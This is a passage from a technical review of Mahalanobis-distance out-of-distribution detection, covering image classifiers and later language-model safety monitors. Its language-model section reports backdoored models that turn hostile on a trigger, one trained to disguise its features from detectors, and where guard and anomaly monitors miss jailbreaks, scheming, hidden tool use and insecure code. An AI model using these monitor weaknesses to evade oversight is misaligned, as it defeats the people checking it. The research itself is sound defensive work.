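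Compact classes sound ideal for a distance detector, but compactness alone doesn't help. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and an OOD image lies 4 units from the class mean, at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16. Further training shrinks the class tenfold, to a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome depends on what happens to the OOD image:

| New position of the OOD image | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
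|---|---|
| 2 units from the mean | 400 |
| 0.4 units | 16 |
| 0.1 units | 1 |

In the first row, the training images move in much more than the OOD image does, so detection becomes easy. In the second, everything shrinks together, so detection gets no easier or harder. In the last, the OOD image moves in more than the training images do and looks like an ordinary member of the class, which is feature collapse. Training only on ID images determines how the class shrinks but not how far the OOD image moves, so it can lead to either easy detection or feature collapse.

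Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, summarizing criticism of neural collapse, note that it often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. A covariance fitted to collapsed training features is then too small for new ID images, so their distances become large too.

### Using the distances to every class

*MahaVar* takes advantage of the arrangement of the classes without changing the training. An ID image should be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others. The detector therefore adds a second term to MD++, the variance of the input's distances to all C class means:

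Var(x) = (1/C) Σ_c (d_c(x) − d̄(x))²

Here d̄ is the average of the distances. A high variance counts as a sign of familiarity. If all the distances are equal except one that is smaller by g, the variance is g²(C − 1)/C². With ten classes, an ID image with a distance of 1 to its own class and 11 to the other nine has a variance of 9. An OOD image with a distance of 6 to its nearest class and 11 to the others has a variance of 2.25.

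*MahaVar* justifies its variance term under a relaxed form of neural collapse. It assumes that every ID image lies within ε of its class mean in Euclidean distance, and that all class means are K apart, with ε less than K/2. By the triangle inequality, an ID image is then at least K − ε from every other class mean, which is at least K − 2ε farther than its own. With C classes, the variance of its Euclidean distances to the class means is therefore at least (K − 2ε)²(C − 1)/C². This bound doesn't cover OOD images, but they can still have a high variance if the encoder places them near a class mean.

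All the squared distances d_c contain the same term φᵀS⁻¹φ, and adding the same number to every distance doesn't change their variance. The variance therefore depends only on the directions that separate the class means, at most C − 1 of them, as RMD does. If an image moves away from the training data in any other direction, the smallest distance increases but the variance doesn't change. *MahaVar* thus gives extra weight to the directions that separate the class means, while the MD++ term still accounts for the others.

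In tests with a ResNet-18, the average variance of ID images was higher than the median for every OOD set, with either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. *MahaVar* outperformed the other Mahalanobis detectors on CIFAR-10 and all the other detectors compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The signal should weaken as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a gap of 10 adds only 0.1 to the variance, and differences among the other 999 distances can easily outweigh that. *MahaVar* reports a weaker separation on transformers with fewer features than classes.

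### Do tighter classes help?

*MahaVar* leaves the network unchanged, so its success does not show that a more collapsed network would be better at detection. Testing that requires retraining, and the few results disagree.

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss, a penalty that pulls features toward their class mean. Center loss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray attributes the drop to overly tight clusters reducing the margins between classes and distorting the covariance that the distance relies on.

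The evidence in *Don't Collapse Your Features* is weaker than its title implies. As in Ray's comparison of layers, the difference comes from single training runs and is not much larger than the variation between runs. The final score also combines Mahalanobis distance with other measures, so the difference is hard to attribute to the distance.

Two other groups found the opposite. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse improves OOD detection but harms OOD generalization. Haas and colleagues normalized features during training and saw better detection, which they attributed to an earlier collapse. Center loss is a different intervention. It pulls each class together but does not by itself keep the class means apart, while SupCon and CIDER do both. Tight classes may therefore help only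 when training also separates them, although no experiment here varies tightness and separation independently.

The degree of collapse also affects which detectors do well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured collapse in convolutional networks and fine-tuned ViTs and found that networks with similar geometry tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the training method. Scores based on class centers or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature distribution did better on less collapsed ones.

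## Can success be predicted from the training features alone?

Training features contain some information about which detector will work, but no method proposed so far uses it to choose one reliably. The user has to choose between plain Mahalanobis distance, its normalized and relative forms, and kNN before any OOD input arrives. A wrong choice can hurt detection. Müller and Hein found that normalization helped most networks but harmed a few. Classification accuracy does not reliably predict which detector will work. Kamoi and Kobayashi also showed that settings tuned on one kind of OOD image can fail on another.

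Two recent studies therefore measure the geometry of the trained network, one to adjust the Mahalanobis distance and the other to choose among 22 detectors.

### Local dimension and spectral slope

Janiak and colleagues use two measurements of the ID features. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many independent directions the features vary in around a point. If r_j is the distance from a feature vector z to its j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate from k neighbors is

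LID_k(z) = −[ (1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k) ]⁻¹

In d dimensions, the number of neighbors within a radius r grows in proportion to r^d, so when d is large, most of the k nearest neighbors are almost as far away as the kth. The ratios r_j / r_k are then close to 1, so their logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is high.

Suppose the four nearest neighbors are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the number of neighbors grows in proportion to the radius, as on a line. The average logarithm is −0.59 and the LID is 1.7. At distances 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, the number grows with the square of the radius, as on a plane, and the LID is 3.4. Both estimates are too high because k is so small. With 50 neighbors, the same two patterns give 1.06 and 2.12. Janiak and colleagues use k = 50 and average the LID over held-out ImageNet training images to get m.

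The other measurement is the slope s of the within-class eigenvalue spectrum. It comes from sorting the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance S from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms:

log λ_i ≈ a + s·i

For eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each logarithm is 0.69 below the previous one, so the slope s is −0.69. A steep slope means a few directions contain most of the variation within the classes. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves the slope unchanged, so it doesn't measure the size of the classes, although Janiak and colleagues interpret steepness as compactness.

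### How well the product tracks detection

Neither measurement alone reliably predicted detection performance, but their product m|s| did better. Networks with a smaller product detected OOD images better. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025), an early version of the study, reports a rank correlation across networks of 0.85 between the product and the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.72 for the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

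They explain this as a trade-off. Classes need to be compact when features vary in few directions, because an OOD image can then differ from the training data in only a few ways, while looser classes are enough when features vary in many directions. But if high dimension and compact classes both help, a network with both should detect best, and it would have the largest product, not the smallest. The trade-off therefore explains why the two quantities might compensate for each other, but not the direction of the correlation.

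The number of features may also contribute to the correlation. If the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 1,000 from first to last, the slope is about −0.018 with 384 features, −0.009 with 768 and −0.007 with 1,024. Larger transformers have more features and often detect better, so part of the correlation could reflect model size.

The correlation is also based on few independent cases. The study's 22 networks come from seven families, and several are the same model at different stages of fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.85 would almost never arise by chance among 22 independent networks, but it would about 1% of the time among seven. Janiak and colleagues had more than 30 measurements, which can be multiplied together in over 400 pairs, so at that rate a few of the products could reach 0.85 by luck. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between what seven and 22 independent networks would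 provide.

### Scaling feature length by a power

Full L2 normalization removes all differences in feature length. Janiak and colleagues generalize it by dividing each feature vector by its norm raised to a power β:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

They then fit the class means and covariance to the scaled features as usual. With β = 0 the detector is MD, and with β = 1 it is Mahalanobis++ (MD++). The direction of each vector stays the same, but its length changes from r to r^(1−β). Two vectors with lengths 4 and 16 show the effect:

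| β | New lengths | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16, 256 | 16 |
| 0 | 4, 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.0625 | 0.25 |

A negative β exaggerates the differences, and a β above 1 reverses their order, so that the shortest features become the longest.

To choose β without OOD images, the procedure is:

1. Try a grid of values from −2 to 2. At each one, scale the held-out ID features and compute the product P(β) = m(β)|s(β)|.
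2. Average the values of P at the two ends of the grid.
3. Choose the β between the ends at which P differs most from this average.
4. If P has no clear peak or dip, choose the β with the largest P.

Suppose P is 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.11 at β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two end values average 0.10, and the value farthest from that average is 0.13, so the rule picks β = 1. If the curve dipped in the middle instead, the rule would pick the β at its lowest point.

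This rule does not follow from the correlation across networks. A smaller product went with better detection in that comparison, but within a single network the curve usually has a peak, and the rule selects that peak. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relation across networks need not determine the relation within one. If a small product itself caused good detection, minimizing it should be the right choice in every network.

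The differences in P can also be tiny. For one ViT in the conference slides by Janiak and colleagues, P stays close to 0.09 over the range of β, while FPR95 varies between about 65% and 85%.

### Why the measurements might matter

Janiak and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation that splits the Mahalanobis distance into two factors. If δ is the difference between a feature vector and the class mean, the squared distance is

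‖δ‖² · Σ_i p_i / λ_i

where p_i is the share of ‖δ‖² along eigenvector i. The first factor is the size of the deviation, and the second is how strongly the inverse covariance stretches it. In the two-class example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have size 4. Their stretch factors are 1/4 and 4, which gives the familiar distances of 1 and 16.

They call a detector unstable if the logarithm of its score varies greatly among ID images. High variation pushes the 95% threshold far above the typical ID score, so more OOD images can fall below it. To predict how instability changes with β, they fit a formula containing log m, |s| and the curvature of the spectrum, with separate coefficients for each network. The median rank correlation between the formula and the measured instability was only 0.54, even though the coefficients were fitted to the same data. Instability rose with β for a ViT but fell for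 BEiTv2 and CLIP models. Because instability involves only ID images, it can't account for where the encoder puts unfamiliar ones.

### The gain from choosing β

The main test by Janiak and colleagues covers 12 transformers and the five ImageNet OOD sets. Average FPR95 was 37.2% for MD, 36.0% for MD++ and 35.3% for MD with the chosen β. For RMD, the figures were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. Most of the chosen β's gain over full normalization for MD came from near-OOD images, where FPR95 fell from 59.0% to 57.8%. On far-OOD images, it fell only from 20.6% to 20.2%.

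The results for individual networks show where the 0.7 points come from. The last row is not one of the 12.

| Network | MD | MD++ | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg, ImageNet-21K | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L, augreg, ImageNet-21K | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| ViT-B, CLIP, ImageNet-12K | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02-B, ImageNet-21K | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| EVA02-L, ImageNet-22K | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

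Over 70% of the total gain comes from the two augreg ViTs, which full normalization harms. On both, the chosen β brings FPR95 back to about the level of plain MD. The other ten networks improve by only 0.2 points on average. Using the better of MD and MD++ on each network would give 35.5%, so values of β other than 0 and 1 add almost nothing.

The rule is still useful because it recognized those two exceptions from ID features alone, but it is less reliable on a wider set of networks. Across 21 networks, Janiak and colleagues report averages of 40.4% for MD, 37.6% for MD++ and 37.2% with the chosen β. The nine networks outside the main test contribute almost no gain, and on EVA02-L the chosen β was worse than both fixed values.

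This small improvement only weakly supports the geometric explanation. The product may well describe how pretrained networks differ without being something a user can usefully adjust. The best β also varies between OOD sets, so no single value is best for all of them. The tests use only ImageNet as ID data, and the rule's handling of peaks and dips reflects curves seen on these networks. Testing the unchanged rule on another dataset would be more informative than testing it on more ImageNet transformers.

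### Eight measurements and a shortlist

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use geometry to choose between detectors instead of adjusting one. They describe a network by how close it is to neural collapse. Eight numbers measure this, and all are zero when collapse is complete:

- **Unequal lengths.** The standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, once for the centered class means and once for the classifier's weight vectors. Lengths of 9, 10 and 11 give 0.08.
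- **Unequal angles.** The standard deviation of the cosines between classes, again for means and for weights.
- **Distance from the widest arrangement.** The average difference between these cosines and −1/(C − 1), for means and for weights.
- **Spread within classes.** The variation within classes relative to the variation between them.
- **Mismatch between means and weights.** This is zero when the two sets of vectors are proportional and 2 when they have no overall alignment.

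Half of these measurements use the final layer's weights, so the method needs slightly more than the training features.

The predictor learns from VGG-13 networks, for which OOD results are available. For each training setup, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier find the detectors that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. They then fit a logistic regression for each detector to estimate, from the eight numbers, the probability that it belongs to this group. For a new network, they shortlist every detector with a probability of at least 0.5, which requires no OOD data for that network.

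The score for a shortlist is its regret, which is the AUGRC of its best member minus the AUGRC of the best of all 22 detectors. For one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on iSUN scenes, the shortlist of nine detectors included CTM, a cosine-similarity score that was the best detector in this case, so the regret was zero.

The table shows average regret on ResNet-18 networks, in thousandths of AUGRC. The "mid" group lies between near-OOD and far-OOD. CTM was the best fixed choice in all three rows.

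| OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist has 55%, 75% and 80% less regret than the best fixed detector. But it contains about eight detectors, and the score counts only the best of them, which the user can't identify without OOD data. Choosing eight detectors at random achieves more than half of each reduction. The predicted shortlist has 36% less regret than random shortlists on near and mid data, and 65% less on far data.

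The geometry is more informative among the 11 detectors that use the features. For these, the predicted shortlists had a regret of 0.87 to 1.76, compared with 5.32 to 8.59 for random shortlists. Always using CTM was still slightly better on near-OOD data, with a regret of 1.58 compared with 1.76. Among detectors that use only logits or softmax outputs, the predictor did no better than chance.

There is also little evidence about Mahalanobis detectors. MD++ was in the top group in only 7 of the 168 combinations of training setup and OOD distance. For ResNet-18, the MD++ regression separated the cases where MD++ was among the three best detectors from the others with an AUROC of just 64%.

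### Transfer beyond related networks

VGG-13 and ResNet-18 are both convolutional networks, and here they were trained on the same datasets with the same methods. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also applied the predictor, without retraining it, to three other groups of networks. "Frozen encoders" are DINOv2 and CLIP models with a new linear classifier on top. The "best fixed detector" is the one that performed best on the same tests.

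| Networks | OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Best fixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fine-tuned ViTs | All | 3.01 | 2.08 | 7.51 |
| 40 frozen encoders | Near | 4.32 | 1.84 | 6.03 |
| 40 frozen encoders | Mid | 1.63 | 2.63 | 2.07 |
| 40 frozen encoders | Far | 8.08 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| 47 ImageNet networks | All | 1.05 | 1.25 | 4.64 |

The predicted shortlist was worse than a random one on the ViTs and much worse on far-OOD data for the frozen encoders, where always using MD++ was best. The detectors that suit these networks rarely win on VGG-13, so the predictor rarely recommends them. Training the predictor on ViTs from three datasets and testing it on the fourth raised average regret to 12.03, mainly because it recommended almost nothing for one dataset.

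On ImageNet, the shortlist included the best detector in 57% of cases, compared with 37% for a random shortlist. It reduced regret only slightly because several detectors usually performed almost equally well. Results were best for 16 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, where regret on near-OOD data was 0.30, compared with 1.03 for random shortlists. For six ConvNeXts, always using MD++ worked better than following the predictor.

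The link between geometry and detector rankings may partly reflect the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the link held in all four groups of networks after they controlled for classification performance. When they compared only networks trained on the same dataset, it disappeared for one of the three VGG-13 training methods. For ViTs, it was no longer significant after they controlled for performance, dataset and learning rate together.

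The predictor is also hard to apply to a single trained network, because it uses where each of the eight measurements falls relative to other networks of the same architecture, rather than its raw value. Someone with only one network would have to train more for comparison or assume that the VGG-13 scale applies.

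## Do these distances work in language models?

Feature distances can measure how closely a text resembles a set of reference texts, and they do this well in models fine-tuned for one task. They are much less reliable for detecting wrong answers or prompts that a model processed in an unusual way. A question that resembles the reference texts can still get a wrong answer, and an ordinary-looking prompt can activate hidden behavior.

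### From many tokens to one score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a feature vector for each token at every layer. A 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers therefore has 3,200 feature vectors. To get one score, the designer of a detector must choose which layer to use, how to combine the token vectors, and whether to use the prompt or the output.

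The usual method, as *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes it, averages the last layer's vectors over all tokens of the input or of the generated output. Another option uses only the last token's vector. In models that process text from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text.

Averaging a text's token features can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-feature example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. A Gaussian fitted to the individual tokens of familiar texts can separate them. If each feature has random noise with a standard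 deviation of 0.1, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1 for (1, 1) and 200 for (−1, 1).

A text generator has no fixed classes, so most detectors fit a single Gaussian. Others define their own classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, with a tied covariance, and flags prompts far from both. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits separate covariances to benign and malicious text. Both need labeled examples of unsafe text.

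### Intent classifiers

The early results come from classifiers, which do have classes. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize what users want from a digital assistant. They tested it on CLINC, which has 150 intents; ROSTD, where many OOD requests are vague or emotional; and SNIPS, where they held out some of the seven intents as OOD. The table shows averages over ten runs.

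| Data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, MD | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 97.1% | 98.4% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The advantage of Mahalanobis distance depended on the network. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, its AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for softmax confidence.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa arranges its classes much as neural collapse predicts. On CLINC, the class means had nearly equal lengths and were almost perpendicular. The training features therefore occupied few directions, and OOD requests stood out mainly in the low-variance directions after the 150th. Euclidean distance, which gives those directions no extra weight, did far worse than Mahalanobis distance. This may also be why the relative distance no longer helped BERT after fine-tuning.

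Most remaining errors involved requests close to a known intent. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which is close to CLINC's intent for sending text messages. Some errors came from wrong labels, such as a request for the weather forecast that was marked as OOD even though CLINC has a weather intent.

Podolskiy and colleagues also tried a single mean for all classes. It worked about as well as separate class means and was more stable when they reduced the training data. This matters for text generators, which have no class means.

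### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the relative distance to text generation. They used the summarization model PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. They separately averaged the final-layer vectors of the encoder, which reads the article, and the decoder, which writes the summary. They fitted one Gaussian to the averages for the training articles and another to the averages for the human-written summaries.

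The background Gaussian had to be fitted to other text because, without classes, one fitted to the same training features would be identical to the first Gaussian, and the relative distance would always be zero. The background data were 10,000 web pages from the C4 collection and the summaries the model generated for them. The exact cancellation in image classifiers doesn't apply here, because the two covariances come from different data.

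The main comparison was with perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens it generates. The table shows AUROC.

| OOD text | Perplexity | MD, input | RMD, input | MD, output | RMD, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Other news | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
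| Forum discussions | 80.0% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can have low perplexity and still be far from the human-written summaries in feature space.

Part of the relative distance's advantage comes from using other text. A logistic regression trained to separate XSum features from C4 features reached 99.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs. But it gave near-OOD and far-OOD text similar scores, while the relative distance gave other news scores between those of BBC articles and dialogues.

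For English–French translation, the relative distance on inputs had a higher AUROC than perplexity on eight of nine test sets. Its AUROC was 95.7% on the Koran but only 38.9% on legal text, which shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The legal text was labeled OOD because it came from a different dataset, but its sentences may have been similar to the training data.

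Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarization test with four of these OOD sets. On input features, the average FPR95 was 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 60.6% for kNN. On output features, it was 41.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 39.0% for kNN, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. Mahalanobis distance on output features had an AUROC of 62.7% for CNN and Daily Mail, far below the earlier 94.4%, possibly because they appear to have fitted the Gaussian to generated summaries instead of human-written ones.

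Their own detector replaces the plain average with weighted averages. It learns a set of directions w_j from familiar text and, for each direction, gives token z_s a weight proportional to exp(β w_j · z_s), so the tokens that lie furthest along that direction count most. It then sums the squared differences between these averages and the corresponding averages for the training texts. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight and the method can reproduce ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On input features, the detector lowered the average FPR95 to 4.7%. The gain was much smaller for translation, where FPR95 fell from 77.1% with the best earlier method to 70.4%.

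### What is in-distribution for a large language model?

The classifiers and summarizers had a natural reference set, the data used for fine-tuning, but a general-purpose language model has no such set. Its pretraining data cover much of the web, and developers rarely release them. Even with access to the data, distance from them wouldn't reliably predict errors, because a model can perform badly on kinds of text it was trained on.

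Researchers therefore choose a smaller reference set to suit their target:

- For unfamiliar conversations, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use safe conversations from a monitor's training data.
- For wrong answers, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, use tokens from answers already judged correct.
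- For unusual processing, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, use easy questions on which the model behaves normally.

"OOD" then means unlike the reference set, not absent from pretraining. Feng and colleagues argue that this meaning is the relevant one for safety, because models learn which behavior is acceptable mainly after pretraining. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guards' scores, choosing the weight without OOD data. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations flagged by a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

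| Failure | Guard alone | Guard with MD |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance helped on every kind of failure but still missed nearly all the insecure code. In a larger guard model, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one axis from safe to unsafe. Feng and colleagues suggest that guard training causes feature collapse, the loss of distinctions irrelevant to the training data.

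Using the last token instead of the average over tokens improved detection only after guard training. With the guard's features, detection across the seven failures averaged 38.1% for the last token and 31.9% for the average over tokens. With the original pretrained model, the figures were 32.1% and 32.0%. The guard's classifier uses the last token, so training concentrates the useful information there.

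Unfamiliar text is often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set lowered that rate to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate.

The inverse covariance explains how so few examples can have such an effect. If a share p of the reference examples has the same shift, that shift can add at most about 1/p to the squared distance. For 20 examples out of 40,000, the limit is 2,000, which is below the typical squared distances in this study of 2,500 to 10,000 (distances of 50 to 100). A few overlooked attacks in the reference set could likewise hide later attacks of the same kind.

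### When unusual text scores as familiar

A distance can also rank normal and abnormal inputs backward. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers to summarize how a small language model's features change from layer to layer, and fitted a Gaussian to these numbers for 200 to 250 normal messages per task. On hate speech, a linear classifier trained on the same numbers with labels had an AUROC of 64.4%, while Mahalanobis distance had 44.4%, which is below chance.

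A group of messages can be closer to the normal mean on average even if its center is farther away, because its average squared distance is the squared distance of its center plus its variance. Suppose normal messages have mean 0 and variance 1 along one feature, so their squared distance averages 1. If hateful messages have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, theirs averages 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Saghir found this pattern for toxic and ironic text, while jailbreaks and spam usually ranked farther away than normal text, as intended. Artificially equalizing the spread improved some rankings and worsened others.

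Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. For one score based on hidden features, the AUROC on spam fell from 91.9% to 53.0% when Saghir compared normal and spam messages of similar length. Most of the score's apparent success therefore came from differences in length, which a word count could also have detected.

### Wrong answers

Resemblance to the training data is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In 2022, Ren and colleagues asked people to rate generated summaries, then measured how well the ratings matched two scores, low perplexity and low relative distance on outputs. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they agree. Within XSum, a set of BBC articles, the correlation was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for distance. When they mixed in three OOD sets, it was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for distance and 0.42 for the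 two combined. Distance was therefore useful for identifying kinds of text that the model summarized badly, but not for finding the bad summaries within XSum.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to make distance more sensitive to errors in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens was usually about as good as rejecting answers at random. They got better results by computing a distance for each generated token and averaging the distances. This keeps a term that averaging the features first removes:

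average distance of the tokens = distance of the average token + spread of the tokens around their average

All distances here are squared. Middle layers usually worked best. Fitting the Gaussian only to tokens from good answers also mattered, especially for medical questions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The final method feeds the distances from all layers into a linear regression trained on answers of known quality. The table shows results on Llama for the version that uses relative distance. The score is 0 for rejecting answers in random order and 1 for rejecting the worst answers first.

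| Questions | Sequence probability | Distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic problems) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Distances helped most with arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but on trivia they did much worse than the probability of the answer. The regression also learns from labeled mistakes, so the detector is no longer fitted only to familiar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined version on other datasets, it still scored 0.681 on MMLU but only 0.122 on TruthfulQA, less than half the score of probability alone.

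The method adds under 8% overhead to generating an answer, whereas methods that compare several sampled answers add at least 315%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating feature distances as measures of familiarity rather than of confidence in the response.

### Unusual internal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces in an abnormal way, even if they are correct. To create known cases, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like"). They fitted Gaussians to the features of easy Alice-like questions and tested these Gaussians on hard questions with new names.

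Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 81.6% with Mistral 7B and 74.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral, it was 82.8% on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer and 79.0% where it didn't, so the detector was responding to the context or the processing rather than to wrong answers.

Results varied widely by task. With Llama, the detectors tested averaged about 89% to 97% on arithmetic but only 53% on judging a text's sentiment, even though the model had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Changing the density model made little difference. The local outlier factor succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.97. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that normalizing flows also performed almost identically.

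A detector can combine layers without joining their full feature vectors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced these tasks, trained a small classifier at each layer and fitted one Gaussian to the classifiers' outputs. This reduces each layer to a single number but discards anything the classifiers don't measure.

Backdoors are a harder test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned models to reply with hostility whenever a trigger was present. The trigger was a fixed tag in one version and a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer in another. A third model's training also penalized any difference between the features of normal and triggered prompts. The table shows AUROC.

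| Backdoor | MD | MD++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 94.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Software engineer | 55.4% | 58.1% | 98.2% |
| Disguised features | 66.0% | 85.3% | 100.0% |

The tag itself makes the prompt unfamiliar, so the fixed-tag results don't show that distance detects abnormal processing. In the software-engineer version, normal prompts contain biographies too, and both distances perform close to chance.

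Functional attribution compares changes in loss instead of measuring feature distance. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on the test input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. The losses should move together if they depend on the same parts of the network.

This takes much more computation than calculating a distance, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute feature-based monitor first and checking only the inputs it flags. But with an AUROC of 55%, the first stage would miss many software-engineer triggers unless it also flagged most normal prompts.

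## Do feature distances beat output confidence in practice?

On ImageNet-scale networks, Mahalanobis distance on normalized features (MD++) usually detects OOD images better than scores computed from the outputs. Output confidence is better at detecting the classifier's mistakes, and it also performs well on small convolutional networks when the OOD images resemble the training classes.

### Averages on the same networks

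Three recent studies each compared feature distances with output confidence on the same trained networks, and all three used the same five ImageNet OOD sets. Müller and Hein tested 44 public classifiers, Janiak and colleagues tested 12 transformers, and *MahaVar* tested a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. The table shows average FPR95.

| Score | 44 networks | 12 transformers | 3 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
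| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 52.7% | 66.4% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| Energy | 53.0% | – | 70.2% |
| GEN | 43.6% | – | 60.0% |
| kNN distance | 48.9% | 40.1% | 63.1% |
| MD | 42.5% | 37.2% | 62.9% |
| MD++ | 34.9% | 36.0% | 47.4% |

MD++ has the lowest average in all three studies. Whether the other distances beat output confidence depends on which output score they are compared with. GEN uses only the softmax probabilities, but on the 44 networks it comes within about a point of plain MD and does better than kNN. It sums p^γ(1 − p)^γ over the largest probabilities p, and a high total suggests that the input is unfamiliar. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.63 to the total, while a class with a probability of 0.5 adds only slightly more, 0.87. Small probabilities spread over many classes therefore affect the GEN score, though they barely change softmax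 confidence.

The averages hide large differences between networks:

| Network | Softmax | Energy | GEN | kNN | MD | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 54.0% | 47.3% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-L, ImageNet-21K | 40.4% | 35.9% | 31.5% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
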